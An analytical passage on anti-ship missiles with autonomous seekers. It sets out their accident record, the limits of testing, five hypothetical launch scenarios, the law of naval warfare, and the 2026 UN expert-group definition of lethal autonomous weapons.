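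None of these accidents shows a missile searching for a ship that had sailed away. In at least three of the four, the intended target, if there was one, had probably not moved far, and another vessel was close enough for the seeker to find. The accidents show that a seeker can home on a fishing boat or a freighter, although some descriptions of ship-recognising weapons might suggest otherwise. Newer missiles may be better at telling ships apart. In its first test, LRASM picked one ship out of three, but none of the three was a merchant ship.

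Four accidents cannot give an accident rate either. A missile that hits a neutral ship makes the news, but when one passes a dozen freighters and hits the right warship, nobody counts the freighters. Schulte's list partly avoids this problem because it includes missiles that hit their intended targets, but it ends in 1992 and covers mostly short flights.

### Merchant ships in the Red Sea

From November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, fired missiles and drones at merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. By the end of 2024 they had attacked more than 100 ships, sunk two and killed four sailors. Some of the weapons were ballistic missiles, which nobody had previously used against ships in combat.

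The attacks off Yemen are the largest series of missile attacks on moving merchant ships since the Iran–Iraq War, but they offer little evidence about searching. Merchant ships normally broadcast their position, course and speed to avoid collisions, and many passed close to the Yemeni coast. A ballistic missile covers that distance in a few minutes, during which a ship at 15 knots moves only a kilometre or two. The attackers could often have a recent position, so the seeker had to do little more than make a final correction.

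Many of the missiles missed. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, repeatedly reported missiles that fell into the sea without doing damage. It seldom explained whether the seeker failed, the aim was poor or the ship had turned. American and allied warships also shot down many missiles, so the misses are weak evidence of how well the seekers worked.

The clearest errors were in choosing which ship to attack. In March 2024 a missile hit the bulk carrier *True Confidence* and killed three of her crew, the first deaths of the campaign. The Houthis called her American, but her owner and manager said she had no current connection with the United States. The missile apparently hit the ship the Houthis intended to hit, but they were wrong about whose it was. More accurate seekers would make such attacks deadlier without correcting this kind of mistake.

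### What tests would have to show

War has produced so few clear cases that much depends on testing. DOT&E estimated that adequately assessing the new Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which the Navy began planning in 2017, would take 16 test flights. The Navy would also have to build a computer test bed that runs the missile's actual software, as it already had for the land-attack version. A quick assessment would justify only early, limited use. The Navy had not yet provided plans for testing how the warhead would work against ships.

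Sixteen flights may be enough to show that the missile usually hits its target, but they would be much weaker evidence about the danger to other ships, which may be unacceptable even if it is small on any one shot. If a missile hit a neutral ship 6 per cent of the time, as in the Navy's old simulation, it would still have about a 37 per cent chance (0.94¹⁶) of hitting none in 16 flights. Even at a rate of 17 per cent, the chance would be one in twenty. Ruling out a 6 per cent rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 50 flights without such a hit, and ruling out 1 per cent would take about 300, which no navy is likely to pay for.

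Those numbers also apply only if there are other ships for the missile to hit. Testers clear a range before they fire to avoid accidents like the one involving the *Jagvivek*, so an ordinary live test cannot show how a missile behaves in a shipping lane. They could add unmanned hulls that, to a seeker, look like freighters and fishing boats. A few live flights with these hulls would mainly check a simulation, which could then run thousands of shots through realistic traffic.

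Outsiders could judge the results if the Navy published, for each test or set of simulated shots:

- how old the last sighting was at launch, and how accurate
- whether the target turned during the flight
- whether the missile received any update
- how many other ships were in the area it could search, and of what kinds
- how often it hit the intended ship, another warship, a neutral ship or nothing

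The last item should include what the missile did when it found no match. The Navy would have good reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy could use detailed results to find the missile's weaknesses. But it could publish how often missiles hit the wrong target in broad conditions, such as open ocean and busy straits, without revealing how the seeker recognises a ship. The officers who approve launches will need those rates in any case.

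## When approving a launch amounts to choosing the ship

How much a missile's error rate matters on a given shot depends on what the officer approving it knows about the water ahead. Suppose the target is an enemy destroyer that can steam at 30 knots. The missile flies at a Tomahawk's speed, about 830 km/h, and we generously assume its seeker can detect ships up to 40 km from its aim point. The same officer could fire the same missile in five different situations.

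### One destroyer, five shots

The easiest shot is at a destroyer 20 km away, with the seeker locked on before launch. The officer can see the destroyer on the launching platform's own sensors and check that the seeker is tracking the same ship. The flight takes about 90 seconds, during which the destroyer can move 1.3 km. Unless a decoy or a passing vessel breaks the lock, the missile can hit only that ship, so the officer chooses the target by approving the launch.

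If the ship is instead 280 km away, over the horizon, the flight takes twenty minutes and the seeker locks on near the end. A patrol aircraft has identified the ship and stays with it. Two minutes before the seeker switches on, the aircraft sends the missile a new position, and the ship can move less than 2 km in that time. The officer has never seen the ship but knows from the aircraft's report what it is and what is near it. The missile could still hit an escort sailing close by. A freighter 30 km away is also within the seeker's reach, but a missile that attacks the contact nearest the reported position should ignore it. The aircraft's last report largely determines which ship the missile hits.

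Jamming may block that last report. If the aircraft saw the destroyer at the moment of launch, she can have moved about 18 km by the time the missile arrives, so she is still in the basket. Few merchant ships sail faster than 20 knots, and at that speed a ship covers 12 km in twenty minutes. If the aircraft checked the sea within 52 km of the aim point at launch (the basket's 40 km radius plus those 12 km) and found only the destroyer, no freighter can get into the basket in time, and the missile will hit the destroyer or nothing. The missile has to find her by itself, but the officer knows at launch that she is the only ship it can find.

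If enemy fighters instead drove the aircraft off three hours before launch, the destroyer may be up to 185 km from her last known position by the time the missile arrives, and ships that were far away may have sailed into the area. The officer still means to hit that destroyer but does not know where she is or which ships are near her. The missile may find her, a sister ship, a neutral freighter or nothing. Its software selects a target from whichever ships happen to be in its search area.

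The last shot is aimed at the destroyer's class rather than at one particular ship. Intelligence suggests that ships of that class are operating in a certain area, and the officer gives the missile the area's boundaries and a description of the class. The officer knows what kind of ship the missile should hit, and perhaps what traffic normally uses those waters, but may never have had a report of the ship it strikes. Which ship it strikes depends on which ships the missile meets, in what order, and how well it recognises them.

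### Where the two meanings of "select" give different answers

Selecting a target can mean choosing a particular ship or setting conditions that a ship must meet. The table applies both meanings to whichever ship the missile hits.

| Shot | Did the officer choose that ship? | Did that ship meet the officer's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker locked on before launch | Yes | Yes |
| Late update | Yes, unless it hits an escort | Yes, unless it hits an escort |
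| No update, only the target in reach | Yes | Yes |
| Three-hour-old data, several ships in reach | Only if it happens to find her | Yes for her, probably for a sister ship, not for a freighter |
| Area and class only | No | Yes, if it recognises the class correctly |

The answers begin to differ when the data are three hours old. The missile and its software may be the same as in the shot without an update, where only the destroyer could be in reach, but what the officer knew is different.

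Hitting the right ship doesn't prove that the officer chose it, because the hit may have been luck. A missile fired on three-hour-old data may hit the right destroyer even though the officer could not have known that it would. An officer who fires without checking the surrounding water may also avoid hitting another ship only because the sea happens to be empty. A reasonable test is whether, given what the officer knew at launch, the chosen ship was the only one the missile was at all likely to hit. If so, approving the launch amounts to choosing the ship. The test also works for a flotilla if its ships are still together and no other vessels are among them.

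This is stricter than the American directive, which requires only the best available odds. But "at all likely" is vague, and putting a number on it would take published error rates.

### The law of attack at sea

The law of naval warfare mainly distinguishes military objectives from everything else. An enemy destroyer is a lawful target almost anywhere outside neutral waters, and so is her sister ship, so an officer can attack lawfully without having chosen which of them to hit. An officer can also choose a particular ship and be wrong about what she is.

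The San Remo Manual of 1994 is the standard restatement of the law of armed conflict at sea. Lawyers and naval officers wrote it under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, and it is not a treaty. Under the manual, navies must follow its principles of target discrimination when they use missiles, including those with over-the-horizon capabilities. Those principles limit attacks to military objectives and forbid weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

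The Newport Manual, a newer restatement that the US Naval War College published in 2023, likewise accepts over-the-horizon missiles if they can discriminate between targets. The US Navy's handbook for commanders is more specific, requiring that either the missile's own sensors or outside targeting data be good enough to tell targets apart.

Either source is enough, which matters for the five shots. A late update meets the condition even if the seeker is fairly crude, and so does a fresh check showing that no other ship is in reach. With three-hour-old data, the officer knows little about which ships are there now, so the seeker has to distinguish the target from other ships by itself, as it does when it has only an area and a class. The public evidence is thinnest on whether it can do so. A missile that homes on the first large radar echo would fail the condition in a shipping lane but might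 meet it in a remote stretch of ocean.

Some critics would say that a description of a class of targets is not a "specific military objective". The usual reply is that the objective becomes specific when the missile finds a destroyer, but that relies on the missile to specify the objective.

The officer also has duties before launch. Under the San Remo Manual, those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take all feasible measures to find out whether anything other than military objectives is in the area, and must choose weapons and methods with the aim of sparing bystanders. Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. That helps a commander whose aircraft the enemy has driven off, because less information is then available. But waiting for a better report or firing a different weapon is often feasible. A navy that chose to give up updates to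 keep radio silence has a weaker excuse than one whose link the enemy jammed.

### A duty that needs a link

The manual requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the harm to bystanders would be excessive. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires this when the target turns out to have special protection or not to be a military objective. However, its detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land, and for operations at sea it requires "all reasonable precautions". The United States is not a party to the treaty.

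Somebody has to learn that the attack has become unlawful and be able to stop it. While the aircraft is still watching and the link works both ways, a controller can turn the missile away from a destroyer that has surrendered. Once the link is gone, nobody can, even if no other ships are nearby and the missile is certain to hit the ship the officer chose. The manual protects ships that have surrendered, but a seeker that recognises a hull may be unable to detect a surrender. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubts that the technology can understand soldiers' signals of surrender from their context as a person does.

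Losing the ability to cancel an attack is probably not a breach in itself. The law does not require the impossible, and nobody can call back a shell either. But a shell is in the air for a minute or two, while the drone in the earlier comparison takes nearly five hours to fly 900 km. More of the legal burden falls on the decision to launch as the flight gets longer.

Software could take over part of the duty by breaking off the attack when it finds no matching target. Similarly, the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines requires torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target. The San Remo Manual repeats this rule in substance but has no equivalent for missiles, although the American directive sets a similar limit.

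### How long the officer's assessment lasts

Legal scholars have asked how long an assessment made before launch can stay valid. In *Some Legal Challenges Posed by Remote Attack* (2012), William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force legal officer, accepted that planners can sometimes take the necessary precautions in advance, for example when a weapon will search remote desert or open sea where they know there are no civilians. That knowledge has to hold for the whole search, so the search's area and duration matter.

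Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, raised a different difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014). The law weighs expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and that advantage changes with each side's plans and the course of the fighting. He argued that a machine could not be left to apply this rule unless people constantly updated its information. The advantage of sinking a destroyer is usually large and fairly stable, so this matters less at sea than in a town, but it still matters if a ceasefire begins three hours into a drone's flight, or if the destroyer goes alongside a ferry to evacuate its passengers.

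The military reply is that a commander is responsible for the conditions of launch. The commander decides how old a sighting is too old, which waters to fire into and how long the missile may search. If those decisions were reasonable on the information available, the commander has met the legal standard, and if they were reckless, a court can rule that they were. The law already judges a captain who fires a torpedo this way. By the same reasoning, the limits on area, time and target class that supporters of regulation propose as one safeguard are ways of exercising command. On this view, an officer who sends a missile to look for a class of destroyer in a remote, empty sea has exercised more judgment than one who fires at a named ship in a crowded strait.

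The objection is that the conditions stop holding while the missile is flying. For the officer to know that no freighter could reach the basket during a twenty-minute flight, the aircraft had to check a circle with a radius of 52 km, or about 8,600 square kilometres. The radius is about 122 km for a Tomahawk flying its full range, which takes two hours and 13 minutes, and 220 km for the drone. The drone's circle covers about 152,000 square kilometres, nearly 18 times the area for the twenty-minute flight. The whole circle has to be free of other shipping at launch, and any delay since the check adds to the radius. Commanders are unlikely to have such a complete picture very often. The circle is larger still if the weapon keeps searching after its first look.

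The objection therefore weakens the reply only slightly for short flights but greatly for long ones. Supporters can correctly answer that the sea need not be empty if the seeker can tell a destroyer from a freighter, but the commander is then responsible more for the seeker's error rate than for any knowledge of the area, and has to know that rate. Warning shipping to stay away also helps, but under the San Remo Manual, declaring a zone does not release a navy from its duties inside it.

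The Red Cross's objection, that the user may not know the target, time or place of a strike, applies more to some of these shots than to others. With a fresh sighting and an otherwise empty sea, the officer knows which ship will be hit, the time to within a few minutes and the place to within about 18 km. With three-hour-old data, the officer may be wrong about all of these. An officer who has only an area and a class of ship to go on may never have known them.

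### The expert group's definition

No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. For more than a decade, states have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the group's report, under which a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

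An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), had simpler wording, under which a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. That wording would cover a missile that has lost its link and looks for a ship matching a description, even when only one ship is in reach.

The final text adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets". Before the group adopted the text, the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how he understood those words. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said they refer to a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they identified. He contrasted this with a category or class within which the system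 determines what to engage. The definition does not exclude a system that chooses targets within a category or class. Nigeria's delegation, in another United Nations transcript, supported adding "specific" because it made clearer what people had determined in advance.

On this reading, the missile given only an area and a target class falls within the definition. The shot without an update, with only the destroyer in reach, seems to fall outside it, because people determined the target and the missile had no other ship to choose. The shot on three-hour-old data fits both descriptions, because the officer determined a particular ship, but the system determines which of the several ships in the basket it engages.

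The Chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A missile that can hunt for a class of ship keeps that capability when an officer fires it at a lone destroyer. By that test, all five shots involve an autonomous weapon, including the one with the seeker locked on before launch. But if the exception for targets that people determined themselves prevails, the same missile meets the definition in some shots and not in others, much as it does under the American directive. The Chair said that delegations should read the provisions together and consistently, but he did not say which prevails in a case like this.

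Aurel Sari, a legal scholar writing in EJIL: Talk!, criticised the word "capable" for another reason. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, but the final text only requires them to operate together. A satellite or an analysis program might count as part of the weapon because it may feed data into an attack. For a missile that relies on distant sensors, this could bring every system that helped find the ship under legal review. Sari was not sure that states had intended this. Some critics of the American definitions would welcome it because they want the entire kill chain to count as a weapon system.

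### What the definition would change

Falling within the definition would not make a missile unlawful. The elements require enough human control and judgment to comply with the law of armed conflict. In a transcript from the following week, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair summarised them for states. He said the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and its expected effects in different circumstances. An officer who has three-hour-old data, or only an area and a class of ship, would presumably need to know how the missile behaves when several ships are in reach.

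States disagree about how much control the text demands. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase or rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters a person authorised earlier. On that reading, even a search for a class of ship might be allowed. Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Washington also sought flexibility on human judgment, although the text is not binding.

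Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, and design and development. This is a loss for anti-ship missiles, because an officer without a fresh sighting has to depend on the weapon's reliability in crowded water. The requirement to understand a weapon's effects may make up for some of this loss if states take it seriously.

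### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The convention's five-yearly Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument, which could be a binding protocol, and to recommend its legal status. The Red Cross, which wants binding rules, called this a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

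The compromise gave neither side what it wanted. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU, while seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had asked for formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block binding rules.

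Support looks much broader in the UN General Assembly because it decides by vote. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4 and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These resolutions put political pressure on governments but do not bind them.

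None of this changes how the law treats the three shots without an update. A navy may fire on a fresh sighting over empty water, on three-hour-old data, or at a class of ship in an area, as long as it follows the existing rules on discrimination and precautions. Each country decides for itself what its navy must approve beforehand, and that will probably remain so until at least 2028.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. But it would bind only the states that joined. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, although it reduced its stockpiles over time.
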